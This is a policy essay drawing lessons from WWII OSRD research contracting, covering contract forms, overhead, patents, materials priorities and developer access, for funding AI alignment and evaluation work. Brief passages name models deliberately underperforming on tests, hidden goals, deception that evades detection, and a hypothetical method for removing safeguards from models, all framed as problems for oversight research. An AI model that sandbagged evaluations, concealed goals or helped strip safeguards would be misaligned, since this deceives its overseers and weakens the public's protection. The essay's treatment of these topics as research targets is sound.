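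A letter of intent works best when both sides agree on the research question and only routine terms remain to be settled. In alignment, a letter would be risky if the two sides had not yet settled whether the researchers could use a developer's model or publish their findings, because a team could spend three months on a project and then discover that it couldn't finish. Ownership of inventions can also delay signing, as it did with some of the companies OSRD worked with.

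### Six months at a time

OSRD wrote contracts for about six months and extended them if the work went well, a practice that rested on what Stewart called an "informal understanding". The Harvard Crimson reported during the war that about 1,100 contracts were in force. If all of them had run for six months, OSRD would have had to decide more than 40 renewals a week. The agency could keep up partly because the people who advised on renewals already knew the projects. On the medical side, National Research Council committees followed the work and identified projects to speed up or end.

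Short contracts let a funder stop a project without accusing anyone of breach, and move the money when the science changes. But they leave researchers unable to plan. During the war, few people expected a secure job, but an alignment group that wants to hire a good postdoctoral researcher has to offer two or three years of employment.

Frequent renewals also give a team a reason to exaggerate its progress, and alignment research has no test that would expose the exaggeration the way a flight test would for a radar set. An alignment funder could guarantee salaries for two years and review only the team's choice of problem every six months. It should also state in writing that a clear negative result counts in favour of renewal.

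### Between a contract and a grant

The historian Daniel Fox called OSRD's agreements "part contract and part grant", and the table compares them with contracts and grants. The last column is based on a 1947 report to President Truman by his aide John Steelman, which *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* quotes at length.

| | Ordinary purchase | OSRD research contract | Grant |
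|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem | The buyer | Usually the government; in medicine, often the laboratory | The researcher |
| Who chooses the method | Often the buyer, through a specification | The contractor | The researcher |
| What counts as performance | Delivery | Work on the problem and a final report | Good work, in the opinion of other scientists |
| Deadline | Yes | Yes, for the report | No fixed schedule |
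| If the work finds nothing | The supplier may lose money | The government still pays | The funder still pays |
| Further support | A new order | An informal understanding | A "moral commitment" |

OSRD's contracts most resembled grants in how they treated failure and further support, and differed most in who set the problem. According to Steelman's report, researchers preferred grants because they could follow a promising lead without worrying about contract terms and had fewer officials and inspectors to deal with.

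These are good reasons for a researcher to prefer a grant, but they don't show that grants produce better research. Officials at the Public Health Service had wanted to use grants even during the war, when they fought Bush for control of medical research. After the war, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly went back to grants for outside research, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) came to prefer them too. Defence agencies generally kept contracts. The choice therefore seems to have depended on each agency's purpose, with those that needed an answer to a particular question using contracts.

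### Choosing an agreement for alignment work

The three unknowns in Bush's letter to Kilgore were the findings, the method and the cost. Government can use them to sort alignment and evaluation work, although Bush did not separate them in this way.

When the findings are the only unknown, a specification and competitive bids can work well. Nobody knows how ten new models will score on an established test of hacking ability, but a competent firm can say what it would charge to run the test. It can also price translating a test into twenty languages, hiring professionals to provide a human score for comparison, or maintaining a secure network for experiments.

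The cheapest bidder for an evaluation contract may be the one that tries least hard. A careless tester will usually find fewer dangerous abilities, and the developer is unlikely to complain. The specification should therefore fix the number of attempts, the amount of computing and the hours of expert time. The funder could also include a model whose abilities it already knows, without telling the contractor, and check whether the contractor finds them. These contracts should be short, since a test loses much of its value once models can recognise it.

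An open research contract suits work where the government knows what it wants to find out but nobody is sure which method will work. For example, it might want to know whether a model is deliberately doing badly on tests, or whether a safeguard that worked on last year's models still works on a much stronger one. Several contractors could try different methods at once, and a report that every method failed would still be useful to whoever decides whether to release the model.

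Grants are better when the question may change. Suppose a researcher sets out to prove that debate between AI systems leads a weak judge to the right answer, and after four months finds a counterexample. With a grant, she can spend the remaining time working out how common such cases are. If she had a contract for the proof, she would have to renegotiate it or keep working on a theorem she knew to be false. OSRD's looser clause would let her report the counterexample as her finding, but she would still need permission to move on to a new problem.

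A line of work may need all of these agreements in turn. Researchers might develop an idea for detecting hidden goals under a grant, then find out whether it works on large models under a research contract. A firm could then bid to run the test before each release. The funder should plan for these changes, because the person who had the idea may not want to run the same test repeatedly.

### How OSRD paid overhead

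OSRD aimed to let companies do no more than break even on research because, as The Harvard Crimson explained, a firm should make its money from the production that followed. To calculate each contractor's overhead exactly, the agency would have had to examine the accounts of hundreds of institutions.

OSRD paid overhead at flat rates instead. According to a policy brief from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, universities received an extra 50% of the salaries on their contracts. Companies received 100%, because OSRD expected them to pay taxes. Hayadan confirms that both percentages applied to direct labour costs, which excluded equipment and materials. The Congressional Research Service's *Universities and Indirect Costs for Federally Funded Research* (2026) dates the university rate to 1942 and quotes Bush as saying that a business that left overhead out of its costs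 "would not last long".

The formula was simple to use because payrolls are easy to check. But a chemist in an old laboratory full of fume hoods costs a university more to support than a mathematician with a desk, even if both earn the same salary. Officials and university administrators knew during the war that the formula overpaid some institutions and underpaid others.

This became a dispute at MIT. In January 1942 Bush wrote to Karl Compton about the institute's overhead, and by March Stewart had a report from an adviser who had visited MIT. The main difficulty was probably the size of the Radiation Laboratory, whose contracts came to about $100 million over the war. If a third of that went on salaries, the formula would have given MIT nearly $17 million for overhead, more than half of what all American colleges and universities spent on research in 1940. MIT's real overhead is unlikely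 to have grown as fast as its salaries, since a laboratory with 4,000 staff doesn't need forty times the administration of one with 100.

The two sides kept the 50% rate for MIT's smaller contracts and negotiated ceilings on the overhead MIT could recover. They settled the final amounts only at the end of the war, when OSRD signed special "overhead" contracts with MIT and its other large contractors.

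The compromise would suit an alignment programme with many small projects and one large testing laboratory. A flat rate is accurate enough for the small projects, and checking each university's accounts would cost more than it saved. For the laboratory, a few percentage points could amount to millions, so the funder should agree a ceiling at the start and settle later based on actual costs.

### From the wartime formula to the 15% cap

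After the war each American agency made its own rules for overhead. In 1947 the Office of Naval Research began calculating an overhead rate for every university from its financial reports. NIH saw its grants as help with a researcher's own project and capped overhead at 8% of total costs. NIH admitted in a 1954 memo that the cap was holding back the growth of research. It raised the cap to 15% in 1958 and 20% in 1963, and universities said this still didn't cover their costs. In 1966 the government adopted the present system, in which each university negotiates its own rate based on its past spending.

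Universities receive overhead at a lower effective rate than the one they negotiate. *Indirect Cost Recovery in U.S. Innovation Policy* (Azoulay, Gross and Sampat, 2025) used data on more than 350 institutions and found that negotiated rates averaged 58%, while effective rates, meaning NIH's overhead payments as a share of all direct costs, averaged 42%. Direct costs are those that belong to one project, such as salaries and supplies. The gap exists because some grants don't pay the full rate, and because the rate applies to only part of the direct costs. IFP gives the example of a project with $1 million in direct costs at a university with a 60% rate. If $275,000 is for large equipment and work passed to other institutions, the university receives 60% of the remaining $725,000, which is $435,000, or an effective rate of 43.5%.

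In February 2025 NIH announced that it would pay only 15% for overhead, and NSF and the Departments of Energy and Defense soon announced the same rate. NIH argued that private foundations paid much less overhead than the government and that universities accepted their grants anyway. In Statecraft's *How to Save Science Funding*, an interview with two of the study's authors, Pierre Azoulay replied that foundations let universities charge as direct costs some things the government counts as overhead. He added that researchers at MIT need special permission from the provost to take a grant with low overhead, and don't always get it.

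The cap had not taken effect by spring 2026. An appeals court ruled against NIH in January, and FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026) reports that the government let the deadline for a further appeal pass and dropped its appeals in the other three cases. Congress had also told NSF, the Department of Energy and the Department of Commerce, which includes CAISI, to keep their negotiated rates for fiscal year 2026. Congress barred the Pentagon from changing its rates until it had worked out an alternative with the research community.

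The argument isn't over, and the president's budget request for 2027 includes the cap again. In January the law firm Venable, in its briefing *First Circuit Holds NIH Rate Caps Unlawful* (2026), expected the White House's Office of Management and Budget to address departures from negotiated rates when it rewrote its guidance on grants. The office's proposed rule, published on 29 May, would restrict which costs universities can claim, according to the Daily Bruin's *How the Trump administration’s revamp of funding guidelines could threaten research* (2026). McLean still described it as a proposal on 7 December in *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026).

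The rule could also make American alignment grants easier to end. Singh (2026), in *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants*, cites the American Hospital Association's reading that agencies could change or end an award on their own authority when priorities shifted, and that researchers would lose the existing appeals. OSRD could drop a project too, but its contractors knew the date when that might happen. A small team could be better off with a six-month contract that the government honours than with a three-year grant that might end any week.

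Many young alignment organisations have less at stake in the dispute over the cap than large universities do. The Congressional Research Service notes that a university without a negotiated rate can charge at most 15% of its eligible direct costs, and the same default applies to non-profits. A new research group may therefore already be limited to the rate that universities went to court to avoid.

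### The same salaries and a large computing bill

Computing makes the choice of overhead formula unusually important for alignment. Daniel Gross of Duke told Statecraft that his university's overhead rate is 61%, so a $100,000 budget for expenses such as data, staff and credits for OpenAI's models would need another $61,000. A university can therefore receive a lot of overhead on computing done at another organization's facilities.

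Two hypothetical projects each pay $400,000 in salaries. The theory project spends $100,000 on computing, and the evaluation project spends $600,000. The evaluation team can rent its computing from a cloud company, or spend the same amount on machines and run them at the university, which then has to provide power, cooling, space and technicians. The figures in brackets show how much the university gains or loses after paying its true overhead.

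| Thousands of dollars | Theory | Evaluation, rented computing | Evaluation, own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True overhead | 180 | 200 | 400 |
| Payment at 50% of salaries | 200 (+20) | 200 (0) | 200 (−200) |
| Payment at 42% of direct costs | 210 (+30) | 420 (+220) | 420 (+20) |
| Payment at 15% of direct costs | 75 (−105) | 150 (−50) | 150 (−250) |

OSRD's formula is about right for the theorists and for the team that rents, but it leaves a university that runs its own machines $200,000 short. A rate of 42% of direct costs comes close to covering those machines and heavily favours rented computing, which earns the university $220,000 more than it costs. At 15% the university loses money on everything, least when it rents and most when it builds something of its own. This fits Azoulay's warning that a lower rate would push researchers away from work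 with high fixed costs. He thinks the government should be neutral between cheap and expensive infrastructure, because nobody knows in advance which will be more productive.

The 42% row is a simplification, because 42% is an average over many grants. Under the actual US rules, a university gets no overhead on equipment it buys or on rental costs, but Gross's example of OpenAI credits suggests that it does get overhead on computing bought as a service. If so, the real system favours cloud computing even more than the table shows.

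An alignment funder could avoid most of this by leaving computing out of the overhead calculation. If it gave the evaluation team $600,000 in cloud credits and paid 42% overhead on the other $400,000, the university would receive $168,000 and be $32,000 short, instead of $220,000 ahead. The Alignment Project's credits from Amazon Web Services already make this possible. For a team with its own machines, the funder could pay for electricity and technicians as direct costs. IFP warns that many shared costs, such as a library, are nearly impossible to divide between projects, but a meter can measure the power a rack of computers uses.

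Azoulay would replace the whole American system with a flat overhead rate of around 40%. Gross leans towards separate flat rates for universities, medical schools and research institutes, or towards charging more overhead as direct costs. Either flat-rate system would be much simpler than negotiation but would bring back some of the wartime formula's errors. For a programme the size of the Alignment Project, those errors would be small in absolute terms if computing were excluded from the costs used to calculate overhead.

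### How quickly agencies can sign today

Some agencies now have contracting freedoms like OSRD's. Congress lets the Pentagon and several other agencies use "other transactions", agreements exempt from the standard federal procurement rules. Kraprayoon's proposed consortium would rely on flexible contracts of this sort. In Britain, Parliament exempted ARIA from public procurement rules when it created the agency. AISI has mostly given grants.

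Exemption from the rules allows an agency to issue contracts quickly but doesn't guarantee that it will. Bush could approve an urgent project on the spot and send a letter the same day, but an exempt agency with cautious lawyers may still take months to agree on terms. A good measure of whether a funder's powers are working would be the number of days between the funding decision and the first paid day of research.

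AISI's smaller Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, has a fairly quick timetable. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* gives two to four weeks for the first selection, about two more for the full application and up to four for a decision. A team could therefore have an answer in about ten weeks. Pauling waited five for Bush's letter, but the fund's projects are larger than his, at £50,000 to £200,000 each. AISI also promises a first meeting within two weeks of signing the agreement, but it sets no limit on the time between decision and signature, the stage at which Pauling lost seven months.

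The Challenge Fund's awards are called grants, but they have several features of a contract. AISI pays monthly in arrears, provided the team reports against its milestones, and expects regular progress meetings. This is close to OSRD's practice if a milestone is an experiment done and written up, but if a milestone is a particular result, a team that honestly finds nothing may have trouble getting paid.

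Payment in arrears also means that a team spending £200,000 over a year has to cover nearly £17,000 a month before AISI reimburses it. A university would hardly notice, but a three-person non-profit might have to delay hiring. AISI will consider one payment in advance in exceptional cases. It could offer this routinely to small organisations. It could also send every winner a letter on the day of the decision, promising to cover salaries from that date.

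## Settling rights to inventions and access to company information

Companies that were happy with OSRD's cost terms could still object to its patent terms. NDRC's first patent clause, later known as the short form, gave the government sole power to decide whether to patent an invention made under a contract and who would own the patent. The principle was that the public should own what it had paid for, but several firms refused to sign.

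### What the companies wanted

Irvin Stewart, whom Gross and Sampat quote, thought the companies had a reasonable case. NDRC was asking them to move their best people from their own projects to the government's, at cost. Much of the work was close to what the companies already did, and some of it only adapted inventions they had made with their own money. Suppose a firm had spent ten years developing a radio valve, and NDRC then paid for three months' work to make it tougher. Under the short form, the government could take the rights to the tougher version, license it to the firm's competitors and refuse a licence to the firm.

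After long negotiations, NDRC wrote a second clause, called the long form, which gave the contractor the first right to patent. The government got a free and irrevocable licence, but only for military, naval and national defence purposes. NDRC had tried and failed to get a licence for every government use, so a civilian agency might later have had to pay for an invention that taxpayers had financed.

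| | Short form | Long form |
|---|---|---|
| Who owned an invention | Whoever the government chose, usually the government itself | The contractor, if it applied for a patent |
| If the contractor did not want a patent | The contractor had no say | The government could apply, and the contractor got a free, non-exclusive licence |
| What the government could do | Anything, including license competitors | Make and use the invention for defence without paying |
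| What the contractor could do | Only what the government allowed | Use it, sell it, or keep competitors from using it |
| Who had to report inventions | Presumably the contractor, since the government could not otherwise decide what to patent | The contractor, before the final settlement of the contract |
| Where OSRD used it | Radar at MIT, rockets at Caltech, submarine detection at Columbia; medicine; atomic fission from 1942 | Almost all contracts with companies and about half of those with universities |

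OSRD generally kept the short form where it had supplied much of the equipment, staff and training. MIT, for example, could hardly argue that the Radiation Laboratory's inventions came from its own earlier investment. Few people in medicine objected, because opposition to patenting publicly funded work was already strong there.

Kreeger reported in *The Control of Patent Rights Resulting from Federal Research* (1947) that the government took ownership of inventions under about a third of OSRD's contracts. Those contracts accounted for two-thirds of the money, or more than $325 million, so the concession to industry affected most contracts but a minority of the spending.

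Disputes continued under the long form. *The Counterproductive Management of Science in the Second World War* cites one with General Motors and another with the radio company Raytheon, which may have been OSRD's most serious. In November 1947, when OSRD was down to 14 staff, it still could not officially close 260 contracts because of patent matters.

### Rewriting the fission contracts

The first contracts for atomic fission used the long form. In late spring 1942 Roosevelt directed Bush to arrange, as far as possible, for the government to own the patents. According to Kreeger, virtually all the contractors agreed to change their existing contracts, and they gave up some inventions for which they had already applied for patents.

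Gross and Sampat explain that OSRD switched from the long form to the short form once it became clear that the research might lead to a bomb. The long form would have let the government build one without paying royalties, since a bomb was plainly for national defence. But private companies would have held patents on ways to separate uranium or run a reactor, and could have decided who else used them. The short form gave the government control of the whole technology, including any civilian uses. Congress followed the same policy in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

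Alignment research could produce a similar surprise. A team studying how safeguards fail might discover a cheap way to remove them from every current model. The funder would then care more about who else could get the method than about its own right to use it. The funder would do better to cover such cases in the original contract than to rely on renegotiating later, because an AI company has less reason than a wartime contractor to agree to new terms. The government would also find it harder to regain control of a method people had already read than to take over a patent.

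### Would the firms really have stayed away?

Bush and the armed services argued that the best industrial laboratories would turn down government research if they could not keep the patents. Kreeger thought this exaggerated. His best evidence comes from the Army's Quartermaster Corps, which for about six months before April 1945 tried to get ownership of inventions in all its development contracts. It succeeded in about half of them, although the same companies could get better terms from the Navy or from other parts of the Army. The War Department as a whole got ownership in fewer than 1% of its research contracts, which suggests it had seldom asked for it.

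This evidence is useful, but there isn't much of it. The Corps had only 14 contracts with such a clause, so its success rate is based on perhaps 28 cases, and it dropped the clause when a contractor raised convincing objections. Kreeger also cites the rewritten fission contracts and the government's synthetic rubber programme, which reserved the power to open inventions to the whole industry and had no trouble finding contractors. But fission was secret and had no civilian market yet, so the fission contractors were giving up something of very uncertain value.

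He also makes a point about price. The services warned that companies would charge more if they lost the patents. OSRD paid its contractors by the same formula whichever clause they signed, so it did not pay more, at least on paper, when the government kept the patents. A company that lost the patents could still have assigned its second-best people to the work.

Both sides had a stake in the argument. Kreeger had edited the Attorney General's report that recommended government ownership, and the account of the firms' refusal comes from Stewart, whose agency had made the concession. Most likely, a small number of firms with valuable knowledge of their own really would have refused, and many others got the long form because it was available. OSRD might have done better to reserve the long form for contractors that could show earlier work of their own.

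Bush argued that some inventions need an exclusive owner, because nobody will pay to develop a product that competitors can copy. Kreeger disagreed, citing the Alien Property Custodian, the office that held patents seized from the enemy. It offered free, non-exclusive licences on some 22,000 inventions, and almost 1,000 licensees took them up. It also offered exclusive licences to anyone who could show a need for one, but only seven applicants made a preliminary request and none completed it. This is fairly strong evidence against Bush's view where inventions were ready to use, but weaker evidence where they still needed years of expensive work.

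Kreeger's side of this argument looks stronger for alignment. A developer that adopts a better way of monitoring its models benefits even if every competitor adopts it too, and the public benefits more if they all do. The exception is a start-up that may need some protection to raise money because it hopes to sell the monitoring tool.

### Compounds submitted in confidence

The search for malaria drugs needed compounds that companies already had in their laboratories. A company that handed one over risked revealing a product it might want to sell. CMR therefore set up categories of information that let firms submit compounds for testing in confidence where they had a commercial interest.

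William Mansfield Clark, who led the malaria programme, was anxious to protect the companies, but Bush and A. N. Richards, CMR's chairman, wanted more sharing and disclosure. Gross and Sampat write that the arrangement caused considerable controversy.

Clark could point to the programme's final survey, which covered compounds from more than 100 firms and institutions. Many of the firms never signed a formal contract, perhaps because of the short-form patent clause that was standard in medicine. If so, a promise of confidentiality brought in companies that the government's patent terms would have kept out. Confidentiality also had a less visible drawback, because a chemist elsewhere could spend months making a close relative of a compound without knowing that it had already failed in a confidential test.

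CMR could have reduced the harm from secrecy by setting an end date for each promise of secrecy, or by naming a failed compound's chemical family without publishing its exact structure. An alignment programme could do something similar with failed safety methods. A developer may not want to reveal how it trains its models, but it could let a public body announce that a certain kind of training had made deception harder to detect, without naming the developer.

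Companies also worried that the people who handled their information might use it to claim inventions of their own. OSRD required its technical staff to give up rights to any inventions they made on the job. Bush said contractors trusted these officials partly because they were not seeking rights for themselves. The Army's Signal Corps had found commercial laboratories reluctant to show their newest ideas to government engineers who might patent an improvement and then charge royalties on it.

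AI evaluators are in a similar position. Few will patent anything, but an evaluator who has seen how one developer trains its models could join another developer or start a company. A developer that expects this will show the evaluator as little as it can.

### Contracts that paid nothing

CMR gave the companies in its synthetic penicillin programme token contracts without funding. According to Gross and Sampat, the contracts served mainly to help the companies license inventions to each other and keep sharing information.

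A company had a reason to sign even though it received no payment. If a competitor patented one step of the synthesis, the other companies might be unable to proceed, and a company that did not sign would also miss what the others were learning. The contract let the government set rules for the exchange without buying the research.

One way to write such a rule is to let the owner keep the patent but require them to license it to anyone who will pay a reasonable royalty. The Department of the Interior did this in its joint research with companies, as Kreeger describes. The weakness of this method is that somebody has to decide what royalty is reasonable. In radar, where many contractors and both services were inventing at the same time, OSRD instead ran a government programme to exchange inventions and coordinate patent applications.

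Competitors that pool their research can also violate antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain competition. The drug companies had reason to worry that meetings about penicillin would attract an investigation, so CMR negotiated waivers for them.

AI developers might want similar protection before they exchange details of attacks on their models or of accidents during training. The antitrust waiver should be narrow. It could cover technical safety information but not prices, customers or wages, and it could require a government official to be present and a record of what each company disclosed. An agreement to delay the release of dangerous models might be the most valuable one the companies could make, but it would be more difficult to allow because it restricts output, which antitrust law exists to prevent. Governments should decide openly whether to allow such an agreement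 and not leave the decision to a waiver written for research.

A token contract would suit a developer that has plenty of money but holds something the programme needs. The developer might promise to supply a model and report incidents in return for the programme's unpublished findings and other members' incident reports. This would work only if the reports were worth having. A developer with the best safety team might reasonably expect to give more than it got.

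### What AISI and CAISI can see

Patents are a small part of the problem in AI. Researchers checking whether a model is safe need to use it, often before release. They may also need records of how the developer trained it and data on occasions when it did something it shouldn't have. A developer can keep all of this secret indefinitely, whereas an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it.

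CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has some of this access through agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. They let the government evaluate models before and after release and do related research. Developers frequently provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, because evaluators can't tell whether a model that refuses a dangerous request could have carried it out. The agreements also allow classified testing, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) adds that CAISI's 2024 partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic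 were continuing under updated memoranda.

This is a good deal of access to models. NIST also mentions information-sharing, but doesn't specifically mention training records or incident data. Without them, an evaluator can find that a model behaves badly but may struggle to find out why.

The arrangements are legally voluntary. In June President Trump signed an order inviting developers to give national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI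 and Nvidia signed a further set of voluntary safety commitments, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

AISI also relies on developers' cooperation to test models before release, and it nearly lost that cooperation in September. The White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. By 11 October the administration had dropped its request, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times. Developers can now give AISI early access without displeasing the administration, but they are not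 obliged to.

A developer can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, but if it wants to stay on good terms with the government, it may comply even with a request that has no legal force. The fission contractors of 1942 were in a similar position when Bush asked them for their patents.

### What the bills would compel

Three bills before Congress would replace some of this goodwill with legal duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026.

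| Bill | Who would test models | What developers would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators placed inside the companies | Tests before internal or public use, government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions that harm others |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

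The SAFE AI Act would go furthest on access. Its evaluators would see models that developers use only internally, which a review tied to public release would miss. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improved. But most of its measures would not begin for 18 months, and it has only one Republican backer. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, included incident reporting, independent audits and published descriptions of models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

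Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They report that the White House has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If they are right, the bill might affect access mainly by making the present arrangement more predictable and harder for a later administration to abandon.

Research contracts would still be needed. A law that gives government evaluators access may not give it to a university team with an Alignment Project grant, and testing whether a model is safe to release is different from a two-year study of how it came to behave as it does. Developers who are compelled to cooperate also tend to do the minimum. A developer can hand over a model on time but be slow to explain how it works, and an evaluator may most need explanations from the people who built it.

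### Participation or public rights

NDRC had to choose between insisting on strict terms and getting the contractors it wanted. Suppose a strict clause gives the public the full value of each contract, but only half of the contractors sign, as with the Quartermaster Corps. Everyone signs a looser clause, but it gives the public only a share *s* of the value. If the contracts are equally valuable, the strict clause is better only when *s* is below one half.

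The contracts are unlikely to be equally valuable. Suppose one of ten contractors knows as much about the problem as the other nine together. If it and four others refuse the strict clause, only five of the small contractors remain, and the strict clause yields 5/18 of the total value, or about 28%. The looser clause is then better if it gives the public more than that.

The imbalance is worse for AI. If the best company refused, Kreeger's answer was to hire the second-best, which would widen the industry's experience and might spur the first company on. That could work for developing a monitoring method, but not for getting access to a model, because only OpenAI can supply its unreleased models, and testing another company's model would answer a different question.

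This suggests that a public programme should let developers keep patents on methods, provided that others can use them, but insist on the right to publish findings. The programme loses little if a developer owns a patent, and much more if the developer can suppress evidence that a model is dangerous. Developers may care more about controlling what is published than about owning patents. If so, the programme will have to offer something in exchange for the right to publish, such as early warning of flaws found elsewhere or help with testing. The case for legislation is strongest where a developer still refuses.

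### Points for a modern clause

The draft below is an inference from the wartime clauses and the problems described above. The time limits are starting points for negotiation.

| Point | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Access to models | The developer provides each major model 30 days before release, including a version with reduced safeguards. |
| Training records and incidents | The developer answers questions about how it trained the model and lets named staff inspect the relevant records. It reports serious incidents within three days, including those inside the company. |
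| Publication | The public body publishes its methods and conclusions. The developer has two weeks to identify trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it cannot change a conclusion. |
| Safeguards for the developer | Only named staff see confidential material, on secure systems. They may not patent or sell what they learn, and they wait a year before doing similar work for a competitor. |
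| New methods | Whoever invents a method owns it, but any developer may use it free of charge to make models safer. |
| Methods the developer already had | These remain the developer's. If nobody can use a new method without them, the developer licenses them for a reasonable fee. |
| Flaws that affect rivals | The public body tells every affected developer at the same time. None of them may use the finding in advertising. |
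| Withdrawal | Either side may leave with 90 days' notice, after finishing any test in progress. The public body may announce that a developer has left. |

The term on existing methods has a wartime precedent. Under the long form, OSRD often took an option to buy "reproduction rights", Kreeger's name for rights under the contractor's other patents covering the same article. Without them, the government might have had a free licence for an improvement but no legal right to build the device it improved. A free licence for a new monitoring method would be just as useless if the method only worked with a developer's private software.

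Publication will probably be the hardest term to agree on. A developer can fairly keep its training methods from competitors, and some findings would help criminals if published before the problem was fixed. But a developer could describe almost any embarrassing result as a trade secret. The contract should name an outside referee, who would decide disputed passages within a few days and could not delay publication of a study's conclusion while the two sides argued over details. Government secrecy orders need separate rules, because a referee chosen by the parties could not overrule them.

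The right to withdraw should also cover requests from other governments. An American developer could hardly promise to refuse if the US government again asked it to keep a model from AISI. But it could promise to tell AISI about the request within a day, unless the law forbade it, and to keep supplying the models that AISI was already testing.

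## Allocating scarce researchers, materials and computing power

Once OSRD had signed a contract, the laboratory could usually count on the money. Gross and Sampat describe the agency's budget as effectively unrestricted, although in 1942–43 it had to get $6 million from the Army and Navy to avoid cutting back radar research. After Pearl Harbor, laboratories were more likely to run short of copper, machine tools or physicists than of money, because the rest of the war effort needed them too. Training a physicist took years, much longer than the months Congress needed to increase a budget.

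### How a preference rating worked

For most scarce goods, the government told factories whose orders to fill first by attaching grades, called preference ratings, to orders. The Army and Navy Munitions Board's *Priorities Instructions* (1942) set out the system as it stood that February. The top grade was AA, followed by A-1-a down to A-1-k, then A-2 to A-10, and then a set of B grades.

The War Production Board had final authority over ratings but let the Munitions Board rate military contracts. OSRD's contracts qualified on the same form as the Army's. Procurement officers could assign routine ratings, A-1-a to A-1-j, by looking up the item in a directive. To get a higher rating, they had to apply to the Munitions Board, name the orders blocking theirs and explain what they had already tried. The War Production Board approved every AA rating individually.

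Suppose a radar contractor ordered a transformer with an A-1-b rating. The manufacturer had to accept the order even if that delayed lower-rated orders it had already accepted, but it could delay them only as much as needed to deliver the transformer on time. The certificate had to give a specific delivery date, and was invalid if it just asked for delivery "immediately". If two orders had the same rating, the one with the earlier delivery date went first. The contractor could also pass its rating on to its suppliers, and they to theirs, so the copper wire for the transformer got priority too.

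### Why high ratings lost their force

A rating gave an order a place in the queue but didn't create more material. If a factory makes 100 motors a month and customers with the top rating want 20, they can all have them within a week. If they want 300, some will wait three months, and the factory can no longer tell from the rating which of them needs a motor most. Each agency still has to ask for the top rating because its competitors do. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter in a history of wartime administration, compares agencies acting independently to many people writing cheques on one bank account.

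By September 1942 at least four priority grades had replaced the single AA grade: AAA, AA-1, AA-2 and AA-3. Many production lines shut down briefly that summer and autumn because materials had stopped arriving.

The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that took over the atomic bomb project from OSRD, wrote a detailed history of its priorities programme. In July 1942 the project received an AA-3 rating, like other war construction. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved the higher AA-1 and AA-2 ratings for programmes such as landing craft and aircraft, and an ordinary rating helped to hide the project's importance. But when the District needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric in early 1943, 80% of the company's orders already had AA-1 ratings. The Munitions Board raised the project to AA-2X that March and to AA-1 in July 1944. It raised other construction projects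 at the same times, so the bomb project gained little advantage over them.

The District relied instead on a special power, granted in September 1942, to put AAA ratings on individual orders that couldn't otherwise be filled in time. Only its Washington liaison officer could issue these ratings, and he had to report each one within 24 hours. Even so, the District accounted for 41% of AAA orders by value between October 1944 and February 1945. In spring 1944 one Chicago manufacturer, Thordarson Electric, had more than 100 AAA orders from different parts of the bomb project, each of which insisted that its job was the most important in the war. These orders were competing with each other, so for about a year the District had to schedule almost all of the factory's production.

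Where ratings failed, the District used more direct methods. The War Production Board issued several thousand directives on its behalf, many of them requiring a manufacturer to fill a particular order sooner. In early 1944 the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos wanted seventy machine tools, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The District found suitable tools at an aircraft plant on Long Island that was losing its contracts, and stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from taking them. It also borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to use in place of copper in the magnets that separated uranium.

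The District said it interfered as little as possible with other war programmes. But it also admitted that its scientists and contractors, knowing they would get whatever they asked for, placed countless last-minute orders, and that the War Production Board constantly complained about the disruption. The admission is more convincing than the claim because the District had no reason to invent it.

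The government eventually changed how it allocated steel, copper and aluminium. The Controlled Materials Plan, which came fully into force in July 1943, gave each of fourteen agencies a quarterly allotment to divide among its contractors (U.S. Naval Institute, 1943). OSRD was not one of the fourteen, so it presumably got its metal through an agency that was. An agency could no longer get more steel just by calling all its projects urgent, but it had to forecast its needs. The Manhattan District, which kept changing its designs, often forecast badly, so it needed emergency allotments in some cases and returned surpluses in others.

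### Physicists and the draft

By October 1941, before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research involved 52% of the country's leading chemists and 78% of its leading physicists. Later growth therefore had to depend more on younger people, many of them men of draft age.

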